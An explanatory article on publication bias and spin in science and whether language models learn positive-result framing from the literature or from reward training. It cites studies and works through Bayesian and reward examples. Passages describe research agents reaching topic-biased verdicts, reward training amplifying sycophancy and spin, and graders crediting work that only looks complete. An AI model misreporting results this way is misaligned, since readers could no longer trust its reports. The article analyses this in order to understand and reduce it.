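# Publication bias in the scientific literature as a source of positive-result framing in language models

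## What is publication bias, and how strong is it in the text that models learn from?

Publication bias is the tendency for researchers to write up and publish studies with positive results more often than studies that found nothing. Scholars have complained about it since at least 1959 and have documented it in medicine, psychology, political science and machine learning. Large language models learn to write about science partly from this biased record, and some of them describe weak or failed studies as successes. They may have learned to do this from published papers, or later, when developers trained them to give answers that score well.

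An invented trial shows the behaviour at issue. Two hundred adults with insomnia take part. Half of them use a sleep-coaching app for eight weeks and the other half get a leaflet. The researchers have chosen one main measure in advance, minutes of sleep per night. App users end up sleeping four minutes longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from nine minutes less to seventeen minutes more, so the data fit a small loss of sleep as well as a modest gain. The team also compares the groups on six secondary measures, and on one of them, self-rated morning alertness, the app group does better (p = 0.03). A plain write-up might run:

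> The app did not detectably lengthen sleep (difference 4 minutes, 95% CI −9 to 17). Morning alertness, one of six secondary measures, was better with the app, but this may be due to chance.

And here is the same trial with a shine on it:

> Users of the app showed an encouraging trend towards longer sleep and reported significantly better morning alertness. Digital coaching is a promising option for adults with insomnia.

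The second version gives no numbers. It also leaves out that the trial failed on the measure its designers cared about, and that six independent tests of a useless app would produce at least one "significant" difference about a quarter of the time. A doctor who saw only the second version might well recommend the app.

The sleep trial produced a null result, meaning that it did not detect the effect it was testing for. This does not prove that no effect exists, since a gain of seventeen minutes would still fit the data. By convention, most fields call a result statistically significant when data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. People who count positive and null results usually classify significant results as positive and the rest as null.

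The second write-up is an example of spin, which is wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant. Most medical researchers use the definition from Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, which covers the "use of specific reporting strategies, from whatever motive" to play up a treatment or distract from a null result. Because this definition includes any motive, we can apply it to a machine's output without deciding whether the machine has motives. Positive-result framing is a model's habit of writing up results as successes whatever the data show.

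The "file drawer" is the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's 1979 metaphor for where unpublished null results end up. A Registered Report is a paper that a journal accepts based on its question and method, before anyone knows the results, so the decision to publish cannot depend on them.

### The two stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they take an enormous collection of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and set the model a single task over and over: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every possible next token. After each batch of guesses an algorithm nudges the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that really came next get a little more probability. In symbols, training reduces the loss

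L = −Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over every position in the text. A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text. Give it the methods and results of a drug trial, and it will produce the kind of discussion that tends to follow such results. The formula contains no term for whether that discussion is fair to the drug. It measures only the match with what people wrote.

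Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. One part, instruction tuning, continues training the model to predict text, using examples of requests paired with good answers. In another part, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring process grades them, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Grades can come from human raters, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Research agents, which are language models that use tools to run analyses or experiments and write up the outcome, normally go through both stages.

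Language models could pick up positive-result framing by imitating training text that frames results positively (the corpus-imitation account), or from post-training that rewarded pleasing, confident or successful-looking output (the reward account).

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, states the first view, that language models "inherit the positive bias of the literature they are trained on". Lee argues for this and proposes experiments to test it, but has no data yet. The two accounts could both be partly right, but the corpus-imitation account requires the text to be substantially skewed toward positive results.

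### Selection and wording

Skewed in what way, though? A finished study can mislead the public in two quite different ways. Its results may never appear, or they may appear in flattering words. Call these selection and wording. Write r for a result and w for the words that describe it. Then the mix of results and words that a reader meets in print is

P(r, w | in print) = P(r | in print) × P(w | r, in print).

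Selection distorts the share of published results that are null, and spin distorts how the published null results are described.

Selective publication and spin, the favourable wording of null results, can occur independently. A field could publish all its null results and spin every one, or publish almost none and describe those few accurately. Registered Reports are designed to reduce selection and do little by themselves about wording. Selection could plausibly teach a model to expect studies to succeed, while spin could teach it what to write when one has not. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other, so they are worth measuring separately.

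### Which results reach print

The widest count comes from political science. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, assembled 101,475 articles that 156 journals had published since 2010. They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, go through the full texts and code each article's methods and the kind of findings in its abstract. To check the coding, they had graduate students and a larger model code a sample of articles independently, and a professor settled the disagreements without knowing who had said what. GPT-5 mini missed fewer features than the students did. (The students found the work boring, which may have had something to do with it.)

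Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% had a non-null result in the abstract, 18% had a null one, and just 1.7% had only null results.

A literature full of positive results is not automatically a biased one. Perhaps political scientists mostly test ideas that are true. Briggs and colleagues answer this with a small model. The chance that a single test comes out null is

ρ = 1 − πφ − (1 − π)α,

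where π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, φ is statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists) and α is the rate of false positives. For power they take 0.25, an earlier estimate for the discipline. They set π at a generous 0.75 and α at the usual 0.05, and out comes ρ = 0.80. Four tests in five should find nothing.

Suppose a typical study runs five independent tests. All five will come out null in 0.8⁵ of studies, or about a third. That share falls to the 1.7% found in the journals only if such a study has about a 3.8% chance of appearing with any of its null results in the abstract. By comparison, a study with one significant result and four null ones has about a 19.5% chance of mentioning a null result next to the significant one. These figures depend on the inputs, and nobody can observe π. But Briggs and colleagues vary the inputs widely, and across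 the range they find plausible, a significant result remains ten to a hundred times as likely as a null one to enter the published record.

The share of abstracts reporting only null results barely changed as political scientists took up open data and preregistration (posting an analysis plan before seeing the results). It was 1.8% in 2010–2014 and 1.7% in 2020–2024. Null-only abstracts were more common among the 1,098 preregistered articles, at 6.3%, and 39% of these articles mentioned at least one null result. But 93% still reported a positive finding, and researchers who choose to preregister may not be typical. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* had the highest null-only share of any journal in the collection, at 13%.

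An abstract can omit a null result that the full paper reports, so the 1.7% figure reflects both unpublished studies and published studies whose abstracts emphasize other findings. Briggs and colleagues say they cannot separate the two, or distinguish authors' choices from editors'. This limitation matters less for what models learn. Abstracts are free to read online and full papers often are not, so abstracts are probably overrepresented in training text.

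Positive results are also common outside political science. Lee cites a count by the metascientist Daniele Fanelli, who reviewed more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 across many disciplines. The share with positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

Registered Reports allow something closer to a controlled comparison. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers, drawn at random from studies that tested hypotheses, with the 71 Registered Reports published by November 2018. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

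If both groups of researchers tested equally good ideas and selection alone explained the gap, a positive result would have to be about thirty times as likely to be published as a null one (odds of 24 to 1 compared with 0.79 to 1). Briggs and colleagues used a different method in another discipline and estimated a range that includes this figure.

Selection alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Researchers choose whether to use the format, and some may choose it because they doubt the effect they are testing. Ordinary papers can also reach 96% through specification search, which means trying many versions of an analysis and reporting one chosen for its result. This turns a null result into a positive one instead of leaving it unpublished. Scheel and colleagues name less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both as a plausible factor behind the difference, but they do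 not claim to have ruled out the alternatives.

Finding out what happens to unpublished results requires a full list of the studies that researchers ran. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) uses the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. Franco and colleagues traced 221 TESS experiments from 2002 to 2012 and, where they found no paper, wrote to the researchers to ask what had happened.

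About 60% of the studies with strong results had been published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Researchers had never written up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication, so most of the filtering happened before an editor saw the work.

Authors do consider what editors will accept. Of 26 researchers who explained in detail why they had not published a null result, 15 believed that it could not be published. Nine had given it a lower priority. The other two had gone on to publish papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples. The original experiments were well designed and used national samples with enough participants to detect the effects at issue, and Franco and colleagues think the bias is unlikely to be weaker in the rest of social science.

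Publication bias has since eased, at least in this area. In the working paper *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) surveyed people who had applied to the same programme between late 2012 and early 2018. Among 107 funded studies, researchers had left 28% of the null results unwritten, down from 65%, and had published 46% of them, up from about 20%. They had published far more of the significant results, at 75%. Among papers submitted to journals, null and significant results were published at almost the same rate (81% and 82%). The 2025 version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, also concludes that the problem persists but is substantially smaller than it was a decade earlier. However, models train on many decades of papers, so a recent improvement in one area changes the overall mix slowly.

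### How authors word the null results that survive

Clinical trials are the best place to measure spin, because a trial normally names its primary outcome in advance and anyone can check the conclusion against it. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) examined 93 heart trials with non-significant primary outcomes from six leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*. Two reviewers checked each report section by section for spin as Boutron had defined it.

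They found it in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. Ten trials had it in the title. In the abstracts' results sections, authors most often focused on a significant secondary outcome (13 trials) or a subgroup in which the treatment seemed to work (10). In the conclusions, they most often discussed only how effective the treatment was (17 abstracts).

Most of the spin was mild. The reviewers gave only five abstracts the highest grade of spin, for conclusions that did not acknowledge the null result, expressed no uncertainty and called for no further trials. Thirty of the 41 abstracts with graded spin received a low grade, generally because the authors had acknowledged the null result or hedged. Of all 93 abstracts, 40 had no spin, so a person or language model learning to write from the full set would have had a fair number of honest examples.

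All the trials in that sample had failed on their primary outcome, so it offers no comparison with trials that succeeded. Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, which covered 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. They found spin in 14 of the 22 trials that missed their primary endpoint (64%) and in 9 of the 46 that met it (20%). The difference remained after adjustment for funding, trial phase and other features, but its size is very uncertain because the numbers are so small.

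The phrases they collected would also fit the sleep app. Authors called non-significant results "encouraging" or wrote of a "trend" in favour of one treatment. One team attributed its null result to immature data and unlucky differences between the groups, then still described the regimen as an important option. Yet in 63 of the 71 trials the conclusion agreed with the primary result, and outright misstatement was uncommon. Spin in these papers comes mostly from the choice of adjectives and from what is mentioned first, which makes it hard for a casual reader to spot.

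The rate varies by field and depends on reviewers' judgement, so no single percentage deserves much weight. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reported a count of 40 out of 51 abstracts with a non-significant primary outcome, or 78%.

Khan and colleagues found no significant association between spin and either industry funding or authors' declared conflicts of interest. Among the myeloma trials, spin was less common in those with industry funding, but these also met their endpoints more often, which would explain much of the difference. Spin looks more like an ordinary habit of academic writing than a product of drug-company money, so it would be expected wherever researchers write up disappointing data.

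### Both distortions in machine-learning papers

Research agents do much of their work in machine learning, so that field's papers are an obvious template for their reports. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 articles that compared the two, 76 (93%) claimed that the neural network beat the standard method, and four reported that it did worse.

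McGreivy and Hakim then found that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) that reported a win for the neural network had used a weak baseline. Some authors had timed a fast, imprecise neural network against a standard solver that was slowed by needlessly high precision settings. Others had chosen a standard method that experts know is slow for that equation. When McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method outperformed the neural network in seven.

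Weak baselines do not fit neatly under either selection or wording. The reported speed-up is real and may be soberly described, but it was measured against a weak alternative. This is perhaps best seen as selection within a single paper, where authors choose which comparisons to make much as a field chooses which papers to publish.

Researchers also choose whether to mention a comparison at all. McGreivy and Hakim compared 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard solvers with a sample of 60 that used physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique well known to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Of the 76 papers, 80% compared speed or the amount of computation in the abstract. Only 8% of the 60 did so, and only 12% made the comparison anywhere in the paper. The two groups were working on similar equations, so the gap is hard to explain except by whether the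 comparison was favorable.

The wording of abstracts also contributes. A few articles compared their method with a strong baseline in the body but a weaker one in the abstract. In a wider random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof, and their review covers a single subfield that they know well. Within that subfield, though, it is hard to see what else would produce these numbers.

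Publication bias can also inflate the results that do get published. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) examine why studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders report lower accuracy when they have more patients, even though more data should improve accuracy or at least not reduce it. They suggest that teams publish only when accuracy exceeds some threshold. Small studies give noisy estimates, so many of those that exceed the threshold do so by luck. Overfitting, in which a model fits quirks of a small dataset, also inflates the accuracy that small studies report. Language models trained on such papers would learn from text that includes few failures and overstates the successes.

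### What else is in the training text

Journal articles are only one part of training text, and some of the other parts report negative results more often. Trial registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov hold the designs of trials, and often their outcomes, whether or not a paper followed. Replication studies regularly fail to find the original effect. Doctoral students must submit a thesis even when their experiments did not work, and programmers on forums write at length about things that broke. There is also a sizeable literature on publication bias itself, so a model can learn to describe the problem fluently whether or not it avoids the bias when reporting its own results.

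Other kinds of training text are probably more skewed towards good news than journal articles are. Singstock and colleagues note that press releases and news coverage may amplify the spin in a paper. Company announcements seldom dwell on failures.

A few openly documented text collections list biomedical articles and preprints among their contents. But most developers of leading models do not disclose what share of their training text is scientific, or how much of it consists of abstracts, full papers or registry entries, so people outside those companies don't know the balance of these sources. Developers also filter their text for quality and repeat the parts they value, and either step could give polished, published prose more weight than forum posts about failed experiments.

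## How could imitating the literature make a model frame results as positive?

Two patterns in published papers could make a base model's discussion of a new trial too positive. Most papers report success, so a model trained on them gives success a high probability before it has processed any of the trial's data. Authors also describe certain kinds of data in conventional ways, so the model learns which words tend to follow a missed primary endpoint or a p-value of 0.06.

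A little notation shows how the two fit together. Let d be the data in the prompt and w the wording of the discussion. A model that has learned its training text well gives a wording the probability

p(w | d) = p(w | positive, d) × p(positive | d) + p(w | null, d) × p(null | d).

Selective publication distorts p(positive | d), the probability that a result counts as a success given the data shown, d, while spin distorts p(w | null, d), the probability that authors describe a null result with the wording w given those data.

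If the prompt states plainly that the primary outcome did not differ between the groups, p(null | d) is close to 1. It would be close to 1 in any field, however few null results the journals print, so the studies in the file drawer hardly matter. All the model needs from the literature is a way to describe null results, and it gets that from the ones that did appear. If authors spun most of those, the model will tend to spin as well. (This assumes that the model has seen enough published nulls to learn from, which is less certain in a field like political science, where fewer than one abstract in fifty reports only null results.)

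### When an expectation of success does harm

Data are often less clear than that, which gives the expectation of success more influence. Bayes' rule gives the size of this influence. In the rule's simplest form, the odds of a positive result after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it does not.

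This example is illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities in a language model. One writer has learned from ordinary psychology papers, 96% of which supported their first hypothesis in Scheel and colleagues' sample. Another has learned only from Registered Reports, where the figure was 44%. Both now receive data that favour "no effect" by 3 to 1. The sleep-app trial could provide such data. If its designers had hoped for a gain of fifteen minutes, the four minutes they observed would favour no effect over the hoped-for gain by roughly 3 to 1.

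The two writers would reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The one trained on ordinary papers starts with odds of 24 to 1 in favour of a positive result, and dividing by 3 leaves 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. The one trained on Registered Reports starts at 0.79 to 1 and ends at 0.26 to 1, or 21%.

If the trial had four times as many participants and found the same four-minute difference, the evidence against a fifteen-minute gain would exceed 100 to 1. Both writers would then lean towards a null result.

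| Evidence for "no effect" | Writer who expects 96% positive | Writer who expects 44% positive |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 96% | 44% |
| 3 to 1 | 89% | 21% |
| 24 to 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 100 to 1 | 19% | under 1% |

A skewed expectation therefore does most harm when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is in a great many small studies.

A well-trained model would reproduce the skew, because its task in pretraining is to predict what papers say. Although 96% is a poor starting estimate of the chance that the app works, it is about right for the chance that a psychology paper will announce a positive result, and a model that started lower would do worse at pretraining.

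### Do models weigh expectation against data in this way?

In simple settings, language models do something close to Bayesian updating. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked open models to predict coin flips. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. After seeing flips from a biased coin, the models shifted their predictions towards the true bias. Three flips helped noticeably, but even a hundred did not bring the predictions fully into line with it. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the models' starting expectations and little of it to how they updated.

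Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Showing them example flips changed that probability much more. Adding a sentence to the prompt may therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

Coins have no confusing results sections. For evidence that is hard to make out, the nearest controlled work concerns pictures. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, showed models images that contradicted what one would expect, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Across eleven open models, they fitted the formula

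log odds of answering from the image = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of expectation) + c.

Bayes' rule has the same additive form in logarithms. Clearer images and weaker expectations both made image-based answers more likely, and both effects were reliable in ten of the eleven models. In seven of the fits, the heaviest blur cut the share of image-based answers by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the expectation was weak or strong. But clarity and expectation together explained only 3–10% of the variation between cases, so the formula describes a tendency and predicts individual answers badly.

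*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026), a study of scientific prose, comes closer to the problem. The researchers built a puzzle about twelve laboratories, some of which had accidentally recorded every increase as a decrease and vice versa. A reader could compare experiments that two laboratories had both run to work out whose records were reversed. The best answer fitted 23 of the 24 clues, and another fitted 22.

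When Zeevi and colleagues stated the clues as bare logic, Claude Opus 5 found the best answer in 96% of cases. When they wrote the same clues as laboratory reports in which the rival answer made better biological sense, Claude's success rate fell to 27%, and it usually chose the rival. Its success rate was 79% with similar reports that gave the rival no biological advantage. The report format therefore lowered Claude's success rate, but the rival's biological advantage lowered it much more. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 65% to 77% without the biological advantage, a difference that could be chance.

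The versions of the problem in that experiment contained the same amount of formal evidence, but they differed in how easily the model could extract it and how plausible the wrong answer looked. A result that a statistician would find clear can therefore be ambiguous to a model, so a skewed expectation might do damage in more cases. Prompting can partly correct this. Asking Claude to put the problem into formal terms and adding one sentence about the paired experiments raised its score on the biologically tempting version to 92%.

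Language models can favor familiar text even on tasks where the input fully determines the answer. *Embers of Autoregression (2023)* linked errors on such tasks to how probable the correct output is as text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning (2024)* found the same pattern in OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which decoded a simple cipher correctly 92% of the time when the hidden message was probable text and 47% when it was improbable. Models have improved greatly since then, so these percentages are out of date. But the corpus-imitation account depends on the same mechanism, in which an accurate but unusual sentence is harder for a text predictor to produce than a familiar one.

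### Is it success that models expect?

None of this shows that models generally expect positive results. They could instead have strong expectations about individual topics, and some recent evidence fits that explanation better.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four research agents synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The data always contained the same real harmful effect, and only the name of the exposure changed. Three of the four agents consistently found harm when the exposure was alcohol but usually failed to find it when the exposure was COVID-19 vaccination. This pattern matched beliefs that Yang had measured beforehand, and for vaccination the agents' expectations produced false null results.

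The agents could choose among several analyses that looked defensible, and ambiguity again affected the results. GLM-5.2's rate of "harmful" verdicts differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the exposure was called alcohol or vaccination. The gap fell to 72 points when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when the instructions also made clear that two tempting control variables came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same verdict whatever the exposure was called.

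A larger test is evidence against a general optimism in models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cell. Models saw up to sixteen related experimental results and estimated the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses better than chance, but their probabilities were too low on average. The models also overreacted to each new piece of evidence.

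Both findings fit poorly with the idea that a literature full of successes leaves models expecting success everywhere, but they don't refute it. Igoe and colleagues arranged for half the hypotheses to be true, whereas most drugs presumably don't affect most genes, so a low starting estimate may have been sensible. Hypotheses about one gene in one cell line are also quite unlike the headline claim of a journal article.

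Some evidence suggests that models lean towards positive results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments (2026)* summarises replication work by Cui and colleagues, in which models stood in for the participants of psychology experiments. The models often produced larger effects than people had, and significant results where the original studies had found none. They had no real data to work from, so an expectation inherited from the literature should have had the most influence here. But simulated participants may differ from one another less than people do, and that alone would make effects look larger and more significant.

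### Learning how authors describe a null result

If authors spin null results to sound positive, a model trained on their papers would learn to do the same, even if it estimated perfectly how often studies succeed.

The literature contains many favorable descriptions of nonsignificant results that a model could learn to imitate. *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years* (Otte, Vinkers and colleagues, 2022) searched the trials' full texts for 505 phrases that authors use when a result falls just short of significance, and found at least one in 8.65% of the trials. "Marginally significant" appeared in 7,735 trials and "a nonsignificant trend" in 3,442, while the blunter "failed to reach statistical significance" appeared in 2,578. Among 11,926 p-values that came shortly after such phrases, the median was 0.06, and 68% lay between 0.05 and 0.15.

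Next-token training teaches a model close pairings like this one, between a kind of number and a kind of phrase. The overall share of trials using these phrases stayed steady for three decades, but "a positive trend" and "a numerical trend" became more common, while "failed to reach statistical significance" and "not quite significant" became rarer. Some of the phrases are fair descriptions rather than spin, and many will have referred to secondary outcomes.

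Counts of spin roughly indicate how often a model that faithfully imitated the literature would put a positive framing on a failed trial. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) of allergy and immunology trials with non-significant primary endpoints, close to the 57% that Khan and colleagues found for heart trials. Singstock and colleagues found 64% in myeloma and cite a range of about 40–60% for cancer trials. They also report that 69 of their 71 trial reports discussed the primary endpoint in the results section. A model trained on the full papers would therefore be trained on the disappointing result as well as the encouraging conclusion.

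The way a model selects words could make spin more common in its output than in the literature. Suppose that 60% of the discussions that follow a missed endpoint contain spin. A model that samples each continuation in proportion to its probability would spin about 60% of the time. However, users and developers often set models to favour the most probable words, and at the extreme such a model would spin nearly every time. This example is simplified, because a model picks tokens and not whole discussions. The same process would also amplify honest wording wherever most authors are honest, and much of the spin that Khan and colleagues graded was mild.

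### A precedent in popular misconceptions

A language model can give a false answer because it predicts its training text too well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for false answers. The model may have learned its training text badly, as when GPT-3 got a multiplication wrong, or the false answer may be highly probable given the training text because people often write it. Lin and colleagues call false answers of the second kind imitative falsehoods.

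"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of superstition or misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 model answered the mirror question by describing a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

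Larger models should do better if errors come from poor learning and worse if they come from good imitation. They did worse, which was some evidence for imitation, though the models tested are long obsolete. Lin and colleagues had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which could have exaggerated the trend. Awkward phrasing is an unlikely explanation, because larger models did better on similarly phrased questions that did not probe misconceptions.

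Spin would be harder to detect and correct than a superstition such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. The phrase "an encouraging trend towards longer sleep" is not quite false, so a model that used it could pass a test of factual accuracy and still mislead. The web also contains many corrections of popular superstitions, but few spun abstracts have a published correction.

### Two arguments that models inherit the bias

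Lee and Kargi Chauhan apply this reasoning directly to the scientific literature. Lee focuses mainly on expectations, writing that a model trained mostly on positive results "inherits a distorted model of science in which most experiments succeed" and may therefore misjudge which lines of research are worth pursuing. Lee also worries that a model trained on few failures may not recognise one in peer review.

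The Bayes example suggests that this argument is strongest for forecasts, where there are no results yet to contradict the expectation, and weakest for the write-up of a clear null result. Lee says little about wording, although wording is a more direct way to produce positive-result framing.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) tries to quantify the problem with the null result gap, which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up on replication. For psychology, the second figure is 0.36, from a project that repeated 100 studies. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan also gives rough gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

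The "if" is Chauhan's own, and the 0.92 is a smaller problem than what the null result gap measures. Imagine a field that tests 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. Its experiments detect all 20 and produce no false positives, but its journals don't publish the 80 null results. Every published hypothesis is presented as a success and every one replicates, so the null result gap is zero even though four-fifths of the results are missing from the literature.

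Conversely, a field could publish every study it ran and still have a large gap, because its researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Chauhan acknowledges that the definition deliberately ignores the source of the distortion. But failed replications and missing null results need different remedies, and the name fits only the latter. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original claim false.

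Chauhan then argues that an automated research system would enlarge the gap in three steps. It retrieves papers that support a hypothesis more readily than papers that don't, turns mixed evidence into a confident story, and scores the result with an automated judge that favours fluent and novel claims. Each step gets a multiplier, and their product is the amplification index:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18.

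The multipliers are assumptions that Chauhan chose with related findings in mind, though some of those findings are only distantly related. The retrieval multiplier is based partly on the survey experiments that Franco and colleagues traced, which show what researchers did with their results, not how a search engine handles a query. The multiplier for automated judges is based on evidence that they prefer answers that come first or are longer, which has little to do with whether a result is positive.

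Chauhan also computes the index in two ways. Chauhan defines it as the product of the three multipliers, 2.18, but a few lines later uses the same symbol for that product times the psychology gap, 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22. The first value is a ratio, but the second is hard to interpret because a gap between two shares cannot exceed 1. Chauhan says the second value indicates a "saturated regime" and is not a probability, but does not explain what it is.

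The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index could never show a system reducing the bias, even one that searched trial registries and flagged weak evidence. Chauhan reports that smaller multipliers (1.2, 1.15 and 1.1) still give amplification of 1.52, but any multipliers above 1 would give some amplification. Still, if several steps each favour positive findings, their effects can compound. Whether this happens in a given system is an empirical question, and Lee and Chauhan both acknowledge this and that they do not measure a model.

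Chauhan's retrieval step is also separate from imitation. A system that searches the published literature will find mostly successes, even if its model learned no skew toward them in training. An experiment testing whether models frame results positively because they imitate the literature should therefore exclude search tools, or at least give every model the same documents.

### What the corpus-imitation account predicts

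If models learn to frame results as positive from published text, base models should already do it. Given the results of a failed trial and the start of a discussion section, a base model should spin the results about as often as human authors do with similar ones. It should spin the same numbers less in a trial-registry entry than in a journal abstract. If a base model reported null results soberly even when writing in the style of a journal, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. Spin from a base model would support the explanation, but wouldn't show how much post-training adds.

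The tilt should also vary by field. Lee proposes measuring, for each medical specialty, how far the share of positive results in publications exceeds the share in trial registries, then checking whether models make larger errors where the excess is larger. A correlation would be suggestive, but Lee goes too far in calling it evidence of a direct cause, because specialties with more publication bias may also run smaller trials, whose outcomes are harder for anyone to predict. A cleaner test of wording would give a model the same invented null result under the conventions of different fields and check whether it spins the result most in the fields where authors do.

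Finally, positive-result framing should weaken when a model writes in the format of a Registered Report. In the Bayes example, changing the expected rate of success from 96% to 44% moved the probability of "positive" by 68 percentage points when the evidence was 3 to 1 against an effect, and by less than 20 when it was 100 to 1. The format should therefore make the most difference when the data are ambiguous. Its effect on spin is harder to predict, because the format does little to restrict wording. A fairer test would give a base model a full introduction and methods section in the accepted format, rather than just a label at the top of the prompt. The base models in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues barely responded to a stated probability, and an assistant might tone down its prose only because it has learned what a Registered Report is for.

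## How could training on rewards produce the same framing?

Pretraining makes a model favour a wording only to the extent that people have used it. Reinforcement learning also scores the model's output, and if good news scores better, the model will write more of it. According to the reward account, good news often does score better. Human raters, and the reward models that predict their choices, may prefer agreeable, unhedged answers. Graders of coding and research tasks may give credit to reports that only make the work look complete. In an automated research pipeline, a reviewing model may let through the drafts with the biggest claims. The evidence on raters and task graders comes from chat and code, while the evidence on automated reviewers comes from scientific papers.

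### What a small preference does to the odds

A model trained on reward alone can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually penalise it for straying from the model they started with. Write p(y) for the probability of an answer y before training, q(y) for its probability afterwards and r(y) for its reward. Training then aims for the q that maximises

(average reward under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p),

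where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this result to analyse sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes. (Their β is the inverse of this one, so it multiplies the reward.) Real training only approximates the solution, but the formula gives the direction of the push and a rough idea of its size.

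Suppose a model's write-ups of failed trials are either spun or honest, and the spun ones receive 0.5 more reward. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of spin by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. A model that began by spinning 60% of failed trials, roughly the rate in the heart and myeloma papers, would end up spinning 92%, and one that began at 20% would end up at 65%.

| Spin before reward training | After, if spin earns 0.5 more | After, if honesty earns 0.5 more |
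|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | under 1% |
| 20% | 65% | 3% |
| 60% | 92% | 17% |

These rewards are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for scientific write-ups. But the corpus-imitation and reward accounts can both be true of one model, because the literature sets the starting odds of spin and the reward multiplies them. If those odds were zero, multiplying them would leave them at zero, so rewards alone could not make a model start writing spin.

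The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Training on rewards doesn't inherently favour good news, and a developer whose graders preferred honest null results could train away most of the positive framing a model had learned from the literature.

The average reward does not always determine which way training pushes a model. Suppose every honest write-up scores 0.5, nine in ten spun ones score 0, and the tenth is so persuasive that it scores 1.5. Honest write-ups score higher on average, and with β at 1, training slightly favours them. With β at 0.25, however, training multiplies the odds of spin by about 5.6, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare persuasive draft. Shapira and colleagues prove the general version of this point. A model may therefore learn to spin even if spin only occasionally fools the grader.

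### Do raters prefer good news?

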